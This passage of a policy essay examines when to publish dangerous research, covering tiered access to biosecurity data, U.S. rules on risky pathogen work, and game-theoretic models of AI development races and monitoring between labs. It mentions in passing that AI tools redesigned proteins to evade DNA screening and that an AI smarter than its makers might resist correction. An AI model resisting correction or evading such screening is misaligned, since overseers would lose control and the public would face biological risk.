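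### An unknown misuser and a known rival

People who worry about publishing dangerous biology may fear a lone attacker who could not otherwise make a weapon, or a hostile government that could make one eventually. The diffusion effect matters in both cases, but the incentive effect matters mainly for the government. The Soviet programme grew partly because its supporters could point to Western progress. A lone attacker is not racing anyone, so neither reassurance nor a share of the benefits will slow him.

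How long the danger lasts also depends on who uses the research. Suppose a paper lets 10,000 more people make a dangerous virus, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it. The risk of an attack is then about 1 percent a year until someone develops a defence. If the same paper instead saves a hostile government one year of a five-year programme, the danger arrives a year early, but from the fifth year onwards it is no greater than it would have been without the paper. That year might still matter a great deal during a war.

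RAND (2026) recommends different defences against individuals and state programmes. Cutting off information and materials may stop an individual with little money or skill. A state programme can usually work around such barriers, so it may be easier to deter by raising the cost of an attack or the odds of getting caught.

Written information may still not be enough for a beginner. In a 2025 trial, AI chatbots gave novices little help with laboratory work, according to an analysis summarised by Homeland Security Newswire. The chatbots often gave wrong advice, so the novices' lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. Better chatbots could remove part of the barrier, and the result may already be out of date for 2026 models.

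### Tiered access in 2025

Companies that make DNA screen orders to avoid supplying the genes for known toxins. In October 2025 *Science* published a study of this screening by Bruce Wittmann and co-authors. Working entirely on computers, the researchers found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening software missed them.

According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team kept the project confidential from late 2023, worked with partners for ten months on tests and fixes, and published only once DNA companies had widely adopted the improved software. Computer security researchers treat newly discovered flaws in much the same way. The team then asked government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts how much to reveal. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while others urged restraint.

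The team decided to let anyone read the paper but to divide the data and code into tiers by how dangerous they are. A nonprofit called IBBIS controls access to the sensitive material. Applicants give their identity, employer and purpose, a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign agreements that include a promise of confidentiality. Material can be declassified as the danger falls. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running, and says that no leading journal had formally endorsed such an approach before.

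This is close to what the American board wanted in 2012. It was easier to arrange because the team had started planning before it submitted the paper and the information mostly concerned computer files. The system's weak point is that it relies on a committee to recognise bad applicants. Tiered access therefore protects better against an unqualified stranger than against a determined state, which could recruit a real scientist with a plausible project.

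### Newer rules on experiments and data

The board had also argued in 2012 that funders should deal with dangerous research before anyone had a manuscript ready. American policy now goes much further. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if this could seriously harm society. The list includes making an agent spread more easily and recreating an extinct one, and a footnote adds mirror organisms.

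Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of gain-of-function experiments, reads the policy as ruling out both the H5N1 work and the revival of the 1918 virus (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, 2026). Other specialists are less pleased, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls. He told Reardon that agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026).

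The new rules are much less strict about publication. Journals "should consider" setting up special reviews for papers that might describe such work, but they do not have to. The policy also generally allows purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a list of concern. Instead, a group of agencies will monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Someone could therefore publish a dangerous design even if testing it would be ineligible for funding under the policy.

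Controls on materials can reduce that risk because they still work after the information is public. From July 2027, scientists with NIH funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School. Those suppliers will need software that can recognise redesigned proteins, so the fixes from the Wittmann study matter to many more people than the few allowed to see its code.

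Existing limits on data mostly target known rivals. The NIH bars users in countries of concern from its controlled databases and restricts the use of data from those databases in generative AI. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, supports such limits to keep China from using American genomic data for economic and military purposes. But the controlled-access policy that NIH (2025) proposed in December covers data on human research participants, so it would not stop an unknown attacker from downloading the genome of a virus.

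Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose rules for that second problem. They would sort biological data into five levels by how much each kind might help an AI model design a more dangerous virus. The lowest level, which includes the vast majority of data, would stay completely open. At the highest levels, approved scientists would run their programs on a secure computer and take away only checked results. Governments would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, partly answering the objection that delay leads to deaths. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies a similar idea to the AI tools.

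Some evidence suggests that withholding training data limits what an AI model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model predicted the behaviour of human viruses poorly. Its predictions improved when other researchers trained it further on human viruses, so leaving data out is a weak safeguard if anyone can obtain both the model and the data. Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict mainly new laboratory measurements of what viruses can do, since the sequences of many viruses are already public. They acknowledge that their scheme would need revision if models learned to predict a virus's behaviour from sequences alone, which some models already do for certain traits.

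## 2013 to 2017: the argument that openness helps the less careful rival

Years before any AI model could help design a virus, researchers were arguing about whether to publish AI research. In 2013 no machine came close to human general intelligence, so they relied on mathematical models and thought experiments. They feared that a machine with that level of intelligence would be very powerful and hard to control, and that a team in a hurry would skip the work of making it safe.

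### How a close race makes teams cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to be the first to build a transformative technology. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins the race and then avoids disaster with probability s.

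A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is higher than the second team's by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by going below s − D. If it goes just below, it wins and can expect about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Undercutting the leader therefore pays if

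s − D > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > D/e. If the leader takes more care than D/e, the second team will undercut it and win. If the leader takes less, it only adds to its own risk. It therefore chooses exactly D/e, or complete safety if D is larger than e. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

All the teams in this model dislike a disaster equally, and none is reckless. The danger comes from how close they are in the race and how much they mind losing. Sharing a method can bring them closer and so make the race more dangerous, even if the rival is as careful as the first inventor.

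### Sharing the method and sharing the benefits

The formula shows why it matters what the leader shares. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. Sharing the method might halve the lead to 0.1, while sharing the benefits might halve enmity to 0.25.

| What the leader shares | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The method | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
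| The benefits | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |

Sharing makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Armstrong and colleagues recommend "sharing technologies or discoveries" as one way to build trust and so lower enmity. But their model fixes each team's capability in advance, so it doesn't account for how shared discoveries change the lead.

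Publishing a method may also bring new teams into the race. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 42 percent. With five such teams it is 67 percent, because the best two of five are usually closer in capability than two teams alone.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) calculate how much firms would have to share the benefits of AI to lower enmity. Under a windfall clause, firms promise to give all or much of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If firms valued a donated dollar as much as a dollar of profit, they would have to pledge half the profits to halve their enmity, or 62.5 percent if they valued a donated dollar at only 60 cents.

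Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from such an agreement when the race is most dangerous, because each firm is then most likely to lose everything in a disaster. But they acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt attempts to enforce its promise. The United States abandoned its promise of atomic cooperation with Britain within two years, even though it had much less at stake than the winner of this race would.

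### Why more information raises the risk

The model also has a surprising result about transparency. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and range of capabilities | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
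|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about either team's capabilities has little reason to cut safety slightly. The cut makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, and it probably will not decide the race, because the rival could be far ahead or far behind. But once both teams know they are close, they know that a small cut could decide the race.

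If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take most of the risks. This is fairly safe when capability matters a lot, because a weak team then rarely wins. When cutting corners matters more and enmity is low, as in the second row, it is safer for the teams to know both capabilities. But in the model it is always safest if they know neither.

This is hard to turn into practical advice, because a laboratory can't easily be made ignorant of its own abilities. Armstrong and colleagues also admit that secrecy can damage trust. The teams in their model choose a safety level once and never see what the others chose, so they can't respond to a rival that speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, firms can respond, and timely news helps them keep to a slow pace.

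### OpenAI's case for giving AI to everyone

OpenAI's founders were more worried about one company controlling AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory.

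Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. In June he described the project's purpose as individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces both remarks.

Musk, Altman and others announced OpenAI that December. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best protection against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Levy asked whether their work might also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and that their many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. He was more worried about a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else", because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a bad actor controlled it.

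This is partly an argument for lowering enmity, because a team that expects to receive the technology anyway loses less by coming second. But OpenAI proposed to distribute the benefits by publishing the technology, which would also shrink the leader's advantage. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the race would become safer only if the promise to share reassured rivals more than the publications helped them catch up.

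### Alexander's objection

Within days of the announcement, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander criticised the plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He expected a race between "Dr. Good", who would test an AI until he was confident it was safe, and "Dr. Amoral", who just wanted to finish first. If Dr. Good published his discoveries and then paused to test them, Dr. Amoral could download them and build the AI immediately.

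Alexander's argument depends first on a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from the level of an animal to far beyond human intelligence in perhaps a month. He argued partly from evolution. It took about 20 million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He thought AI might develop in the same way, because once researchers had a few basic principles, they could get the rest by adding computing power.

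He agreed that OpenAI's plan would make the most sense if takeoff were slow, because many people would have AIs of similar strength and could correct them along the way. In a fast takeoff, there would be very little time between the first useful AI and one that nobody controlled, so spreading copies would not create a balance of power.

He also assumed that it is harder to make an AI safe than to make it powerful. Programs rarely work as intended the first time. After years of work by excellent engineers, Google Maps still occasionally sent drivers towards a cliff. Google can correct that mistake, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist correction. Its makers would have to find its faults while it was still weak, and a race might not leave them enough time.

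The last premise is that some rivals are more careful than others. Dr. Amoral would win any fair race because he skips the tests. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good, but publication would let Dr. Amoral use their discoveries without recruiting them.

The two-step race from the patent models shows how much this difference between rivals could matter. A leader that had finished the first step won with probability 0.75 if it kept quiet, and 0.5 if it shared. Suppose the leader would build the AI safely with probability 0.9, and the rival with probability 0.5. Under secrecy the chance of a safe result is

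0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80,

and if the leader shares it is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

The chance of disaster rises from 20 to 30 percent. It rises further if the leader becomes less careful after losing its lead, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the leader's chance of building safely falls from 90 to 70 percent, for example, the chance of disaster reaches 40 percent. But openness might also let outsiders find mistakes. If it raised the leader's chance of building safely to 95 percent and the rival's to 65 percent, the chance of disaster would return to 20 percent.

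Slate Star Codex's second reason for secrecy is that one company controlling AI would do fairly little harm. Microsoft once seemed about to dominate computing, but competitors overtook it, and governments can break up monopolies. If an AI grew too quickly for a government to respond, that would be the fast takeoff in which OpenAI's plan would not work anyway.

This is a good reply to worries about ordinary monopoly. It is less convincing when a company gains power gradually and the government depends on its products and is reluctant to act. Alexander accepted that a company taking over the world would be bad, but thought human extinction would be far worse. A reader who thinks extinction unlikely and permanent domination quite likely could accept all his premises about the race and still favour openness.

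### The replies to Alexander

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who was campaigning for transparency in AI, answered Alexander in March 2016 with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2016). He argued that a fast takeoff was unlikely. The first human-level AI would need so much computing power that only a few institutions could build it. The winning AI would already be using its computers fairly efficiently, so it could not suddenly become much more intelligent by using them better. An AI would also need knowledge, which it could gain only as fast as it could interact with the world.

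He also pointed out that larger mammal brains have more connections per neuron as well as more neurons. If AI works in a similar way, enlarging it may become steadily harder. This is weak evidence, because engineers need not copy the structure of a brain.

Hibbard accepted that open source might help Dr. Evil or Dr. Amoral, but thought governments could find a secret project by its use of computers and its dealings with the outside world. He thought they would then stop it if public opinion was strongly enough against secret AI. Detection is plausible for very large projects. It is less clear that governments would stop them, since a government might well be running the secret project itself.

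The AI researcher Ben Goertzel also defended openness that month. The Multiverse According to Ben (2016) compares building general AI to writing the core of an operating system, a subtle technical task that open-source programmers have done well. He expected a diverse group of contributors to produce a more robust and beneficial AI. But if open-source programmers are good at building AI, openness will also bring it sooner and to more people, so his argument holds only if they improve safety more than capability.

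Hibbard was right about computing power, and Alexander has since revised his view. In 2026 he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he and other critics had not known how much AI would depend on training and computing power. They had imagined algorithms that could leak and turn anyone into a leading AI developer. He is now neutral about open weights, which are a model's learned parameters, published so that anyone can download and run them. He thinks people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it.

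This weakens the argument about a lone Dr. Amoral, but not the one about well-equipped rivals. A government or a large company with plenty of computers might still have everything it needs except the method.

### The email of January 2016

OpenAI's founders were already discussing well-equipped rivals in private. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's post and wrote that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. Hassabis's laboratory had the most to lose if others caught up, which gave him a motive to object but doesn't make his objection wrong.

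Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, replied to Musk the same day, in an exchange published in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). He accepted that if takeoff was fast, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had an "overwhelming amount of hardware". He concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open."

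Sutskever explained that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup."

A few weeks earlier Altman had told Levy, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Sutskever was now proposing to share the benefits of advanced AI but not the technology. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, this policy is better because it lowers enmity while preserving the lead. But it lowers enmity only if rivals know about the promise and believe it, and the public had heard Altman's promise instead.

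After Musk sued OpenAI, the company released Sutskever's email to show that Musk had understood that its mission did not require it to open-source advanced AI (OpenAI, 2024). The email supports this, but it is weaker evidence that the founders had accepted Alexander's whole argument, because Sutskever said what would follow from a fast takeoff without saying that he expected one.

### Bostrom on what to open

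Bostrom published the first version of his long analysis of openness later in 2016. He treated openness as a set of separate choices, because a developer can, for instance, share its plans but keep its code private.

| What a developer opens | Bostrom's main reason in favour | His main reason against |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | More people can use AI, and a small group is less likely to monopolise it | The race becomes closer |
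| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder |
| Safety techniques | Outsiders can find mistakes and help correct them | Explanations may reveal other technical details |
| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals can see whether they would gain from the developer's success | Almost none |

The most important drawback of openness in Bostrom's analysis is that it can make the race too close for the leader to pause. Some safety work may have to wait until the rest of the AI is finished, because it depends on the details of the system. He supposes that this work takes six months. A leader nine months ahead could do it and still finish three months before its nearest rival. If publication cut the lead to four months, the leader would have to skip some of the work or let a rival overtake it.

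Some safety measures also make an AI less useful. Bostrom imagines a safe version that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead might accept the slowdown for a while and use the time to find a better method or negotiate an agreement, but in a close race it would fall behind immediately.

The number of competitors also matters, because a pause by the leader helps only if everyone close behind waits too. As with the unilateralist's curse, having more competitors makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

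Bostrom also doubted Altman's argument that many AIs would keep each other in check. If developers all used the same published code, their AIs might share the same fault and fail together. Even AIs that balanced each other might not protect people, he argued, just as competition among humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once lived alongside us.

It is hard to predict who would gain power from openness. If everyone has the same algorithms, then computing power matters more, which favours governments and rich companies. But if enough computing power is already available and only one final idea is missing, a small group could read everyone else's work, add that idea and win. Under secrecy, the same group would have to discover everything itself.

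### Bostrom's reasons in favour

The best safety argument for openness in Bostrom's paper is that outsiders may improve safety more than they improve capability. Developers soon find out if their AI can't do a task, but they can go on believing it is safe until something goes wrong, so outside critics are particularly useful for safety. Outsiders may also care more about safety than about capability, since safety benefits everyone while much of the profit from a better AI goes to its developer.

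Bostrom thought openness had fewer drawbacks while advanced AI was still far off. Rivals would probably learn most of the ideas before the final stage of the race anyway, so a developer could publish early and become secretive later. This is essentially what Sutskever had proposed. But a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes, Bostrom pointed out, has not made a credible promise to share. Early publication could still help with recruitment, but it would do much less to reassure rivals about the end of the race.

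Openness may also bring the benefits of AI sooner. Almost 1 percent of people die each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept some extra risk of extinction to get an AI that could cure diseases a few years earlier. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would care much more about avoiding extinction. Two people could therefore agree about how openness affects the race and still disagree about whether to publish.

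Openness may not speed up research at all. A rule that forced every company to publish might reduce investment, because companies would earn less from their discoveries. Bostrom thought a single laboratory that chose to publish would probably speed up progress, but he cited an economic model in which free research drives out so much commercial research that growth slows. Altman later hoped for a similar effect. In a 2022 email to OpenAI's board, quoted by Willison (2026), he suggested releasing a small language model partly to make it harder for new competitors to get funding.

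In August 2016, Krakovna proposed a compromise in which developers could publish the code that specifies an AI's objective but keep private the code that makes the AI good at achieving it. The public could then check what the developers wanted the AI to do without being able to build it. This was sensible for a program with an explicit objective, but publishing the objective would reveal much less about a modern language model, whose behaviour depends heavily on its training data and can differ from what its developers intended. Krakovna also noted that it is difficult to verify how much a company is sharing.

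### Is the first inventor the careful one?

The weakest premise in the case for secrecy is that the team with discoveries to hide is the careful one. Alexander assumed that Dr. Good had made the discoveries. Hibbard asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good, and thought the public should be able to check. His example was Volkswagen, which could misrepresent its emissions software because the code was a trade secret.

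The result of the two-step race reverses if the leader is the less careful team. Suppose the leader would build safely with probability 0.5 and the rival with probability 0.9. Secrecy gives a 60 percent chance of a safe result, and sharing gives 70 percent. With these numbers, someone who doesn't know which team is more careful should prefer secrecy only if the leader is more likely than not to be the careful one. If there is a 60 percent chance that the leader is more careful, sharing reduces the average chance of a safe result by only 2 percentage points.

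One reason to expect the leader to be less careful than average is that teams that skip precautions move faster, so they are more likely to be in front. Suppose two equally skilled teams race through two steps. The careful team completes steps at a rate of 0.4 a year because its tests slow it down, while the careless team's rate is 0.6. The careless team will finish the first step first 60 percent of the time. If the careful team would build safely with probability 0.9 and the careless one with probability 0.5, requiring the leader to share gives a 66 percent chance of a safe result, compared with 64 percent if the leader must keep quiet.

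A careful leader in this example should still keep quiet, because sharing lowers its chance of a safe result from 76 to 66 percent. But every leader is likely to think it is the careful one. Altman wanted someone other than Google to be first, while Hassabis, who ran Google's laboratory, warned that OpenAI's approach was dangerous. Both sides were worried about AI safety, and an outsider would have had trouble telling which was more careful.

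Alexander was not sure that the careful team was ahead. At the end of his post on Slate Star Codex, he suggested that several careless teams ("Dr. Amorals") were already racing forward, and that OpenAI might be a desperate attempt by a careful one ("Dr. Good") to catch up. A team that is behind gives up no lead by publishing, though it may still help careless teams.

The earlier cases do not settle the matter. Szilard was among the first to think of a nuclear chain reaction and among the most cautious about it. But the first laboratories to make bird flu spread through the air between ferrets were necessarily willing to try the experiment.

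The argument from closeness holds even if the leader is no more careful than anyone else. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a 2017 essay, argued that DeepMind had once had a comfortable lead and could have taken the time to check its work. OpenAI made that lead less secure by becoming a serious competitor, and its publications made it easier for others to compete too. The essay said a close race would make DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous it was to begin with.

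This argument still assumes that a leader would spend its lead on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader always does, because a team that is sure of winning gains nothing by cutting corners. A real leader may also want to finish early for the profit, or to use the technology against someone outside the race. When Groves learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, he had more time than he had thought, but he did not slow down.

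## 2020 to 2026: models of what rivals know about each other's progress

In the 2013 model, the race is safest when no team knows how capable anyone is. But that model assumes the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, and few real races are so predictable. In later models, learning about a rival can also make a race safer.

### A race that luck can decide

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck affect the result. Two states face the same choices and payoffs as the teams in the 2013 model. A state's performance k is its capability minus its safety level s, and a safe win is worth e, the level of enmity, more to it than a rival's safe win. But the first state now wins only with probability

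1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, both states are equally likely to win. If m is 5, a state whose performance is 0.1 higher wins 62 percent of the time, and if m is 20, it wins 88 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

Suppose two states know that they are level. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by md/4, and winning instead of losing is worth es to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by d in the half of cases where it wins, which costs d/2. The state stops cutting when the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

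s = 2/(me).

In the new model, when m is 5 and enmity is 1, each state chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. In the 2013 model, two evenly matched teams take no precautions. The states in the new model choose complete safety if m is 2 or less.

Solving the same equations for states that know they are unequal gives these results:

| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
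|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 17% |

News about a rival's progress can help or harm. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the leader can be careful without losing its lead, but states that learn they are close take less care.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations: each state knows neither side's capability, only its own, or both. Knowing neither is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own. The effect of making both capabilities public depends on m, which sets how much luck affects who wins. In their main simulation, enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44. With these values, the 2013 formulas would give a 49 percent chance of disaster whether capabilities are private or public. When luck plays a part, making capabilities public increases the danger if m is above about 6 and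 reduces it if m is below that. When m is 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time.

Publicity becomes safer as luck matters more, because evenly matched states then gain less by cutting corners, and they know it. If capabilities are private, a weak state does not know how strong its rival is, so it keeps taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that publicity is better early in a race, when nobody knows which approach will work, and that secrecy is better near the end. The 2013 warning about publicity therefore applies only to races that a small lead can decide.

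Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples are less convincing than their mathematics. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted of factories "turning out missiles like sausages". In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had 4 such missiles to their own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that knowing the truth might have prevented a dangerous race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, nearly all of them built after it learned the truth.

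The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 is a better example of news that speeds up a close race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority because he underestimated Soviet progress, but he changed his mind after the launch. An American satellite test failed that December, and the first success came in January 1958.

The race in the model also becomes more dangerous if the loser can cause a disaster too, for example by testing its own version. Each state then gains less from its own care, because part of the danger comes from its rival. If both contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses 45 percent less safety than if only the winner could cause a disaster. This figure does not apply where the winner-only calculation would call for more than complete safety.

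### When states spend safety knowledge on speed

A state that learns how to make a technology safer can use the knowledge to reduce the danger or to move faster at the same level of danger. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study this choice in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which models a race that unfolds over time. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, safety and research progress are complements in that model, so more of one makes the other more valuable.

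An invented example shows how sharing a safety technique can increase risk. Suppose a state will accept 4 percentage points of risk for each extra unit of speed, and that the risk at speed v is v² points. It speeds up until risk is rising by 4 points per unit of speed, which happens at a speed of 2, where the risk is 4 points. Another state then shares a technique that halves the risk at every speed. The risk would fall to 2 points if the first state stayed at its old speed, but it now speeds up to 4, where the risk is 8 points. If a shortage of computers limited its speed to 2.5, the risk would be about 3 points, still lower than before the technique was shared.

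Gan finds a milder version of this among AI laboratories. In his model, forcing every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. The laboratories respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. Even laboratories that coordinate their pace speed up somewhat when safety research becomes more productive, so some of the speedup is a reasonable use of the knowledge.

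Stafford and his co-authors also found that a wide gap between the states makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high and safer when it is low. In the 2013 model, a wider gap always makes the race safer. The results probably differ because followers that hate losing take desperate risks to avoid it.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Any company that did this might lose to one that didn't. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down anyway.

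At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the highest capability that people know how to handle, and it rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.25, a year of safety research is enough to handle three months of full-speed progress.

A disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It could then happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. A pause lets safety research catch up, but the danger remains at first because the existing systems are still in use.

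A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The firms can race at full speed forever, or they can pace, which means moving along the threshold together at speed g. If one firm is behind while they are pacing, it races to catch up, and the leader waits for it unless waiting would cost too much.

Suppose the hazard rate is the same at any distance above the threshold. Two firms that race each gain 1 − g more capability per year than two that pace. Since each firm's progress hurts the other, this adds only (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of each firm's profits. Racing is better for both if this added growth exceeds the yearly hazard, and pacing is better if it is smaller.

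But if a firm's rival will race no matter what the firm does, slowing to g loses the firm (1 − g)α in growth without slowing the rival. The firm therefore keeps racing unless the hazard is higher than (1 − g)α.

If g is 0.25, α is 0.4 and β is 0.3, the two limits are 7.5 and 30 percent a year, and they divide the possibilities into three regions. An equilibrium here is a pair of plans, one for each firm, where neither firm would gain by changing only its own.

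| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Racing forever | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7.5% | An equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| 7.5% to 30% | An equilibrium | An equilibrium |
| Above 30% | Not an equilibrium | An equilibrium |

In the middle region, both firms would rather pace, but each will do so only if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5 percent of its value compared with racing at once. The middle region has width (1 − g)β, so it is wider when each firm's progress hurts the other more.

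The lower limit is alarming because, with these numbers, two firms facing a 7 percent yearly chance of destroying their own businesses would still race. The firms ignore everyone else's losses, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if they counted those losses.

Two kinds of safety knowledge also have different effects in the model. Knowledge that makes the threshold rise faster lowers both limits and lets firms that pace go faster without danger. But knowledge that only makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold can increase the risk. At a hazard of 10 percent a year, the firms can pace with no risk. If someone shares a technique that cuts the hazard to 5 percent, the firms will race and accept that risk.

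### How long a cheat can stay hidden

The model so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, companies work on new AI models for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a detection lag L, the time a firm takes to discover its rival's internal progress.

Suppose both firms have promised to pace, and one secretly goes at full speed. It gains 1 − g of capability on its rival each year until the rival finds out, so its lead is then

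L(1 − g).

If g is 0.25 and the lag is six months, the cheat gains 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 years, or four and a half months, of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but it cannot go faster than full speed, so it never closes the gap. With β at 0.3, the lead raises the cheat's profits by about 12 percent as long as no disaster happens.

Pacing survives only if the cheat loses more from the race that follows than it gains from this lead. The formula in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives the longest lag that firms can tolerate. With the same numbers as before, and firms that discount future profits by 15 percent a year, the results are:

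| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 7% | None |
| 8% | 2 months |
| 10% | 10 months |
| 15% | 31 months |
| Above 30% | Any lag |

A six-month monitoring lag would therefore break an agreement at a hazard of 8 percent but not at 10 percent. Better monitoring matters most when the hazard is just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. It cannot help below 7.5 percent, because the firms would prefer to race even with perfect monitoring.

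Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag. The evaluator could examine unreleased models and tell the other company how capable they are without revealing how they work, much as nuclear inspectors report quantities of plutonium without publishing reactor designs. If it reported monthly, a company that cheated could gain only about three weeks of full-speed progress before its rival found out.

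This is a good case for transparency about progress, because it gives the rival almost no usable knowledge. But it requires evaluators to measure progress that a company may want to hide, and rivals to trust the reports. Evaluators must also monitor the right thing. Gan points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in his model it doesn't slow the race.

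The lagged version of the model also assumes that a hidden system does no harm until its owner releases it. That is doubtful, since AI agents working inside a company could cause a disaster before release. If so, delayed discovery would be dangerous even when no firm was cheating.

### Who would choose to open a model

An evaluator reveals progress, but a company can also publish the model itself. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) analyzes when a company would want to do so. Each team starts from its own level of progress and chooses whether to open its model or keep it closed. A team that opens its model gains δ from outsiders' improvements and from a better reputation, which helps it recruit. Each rival also gains, by an amount that can differ between rivals.

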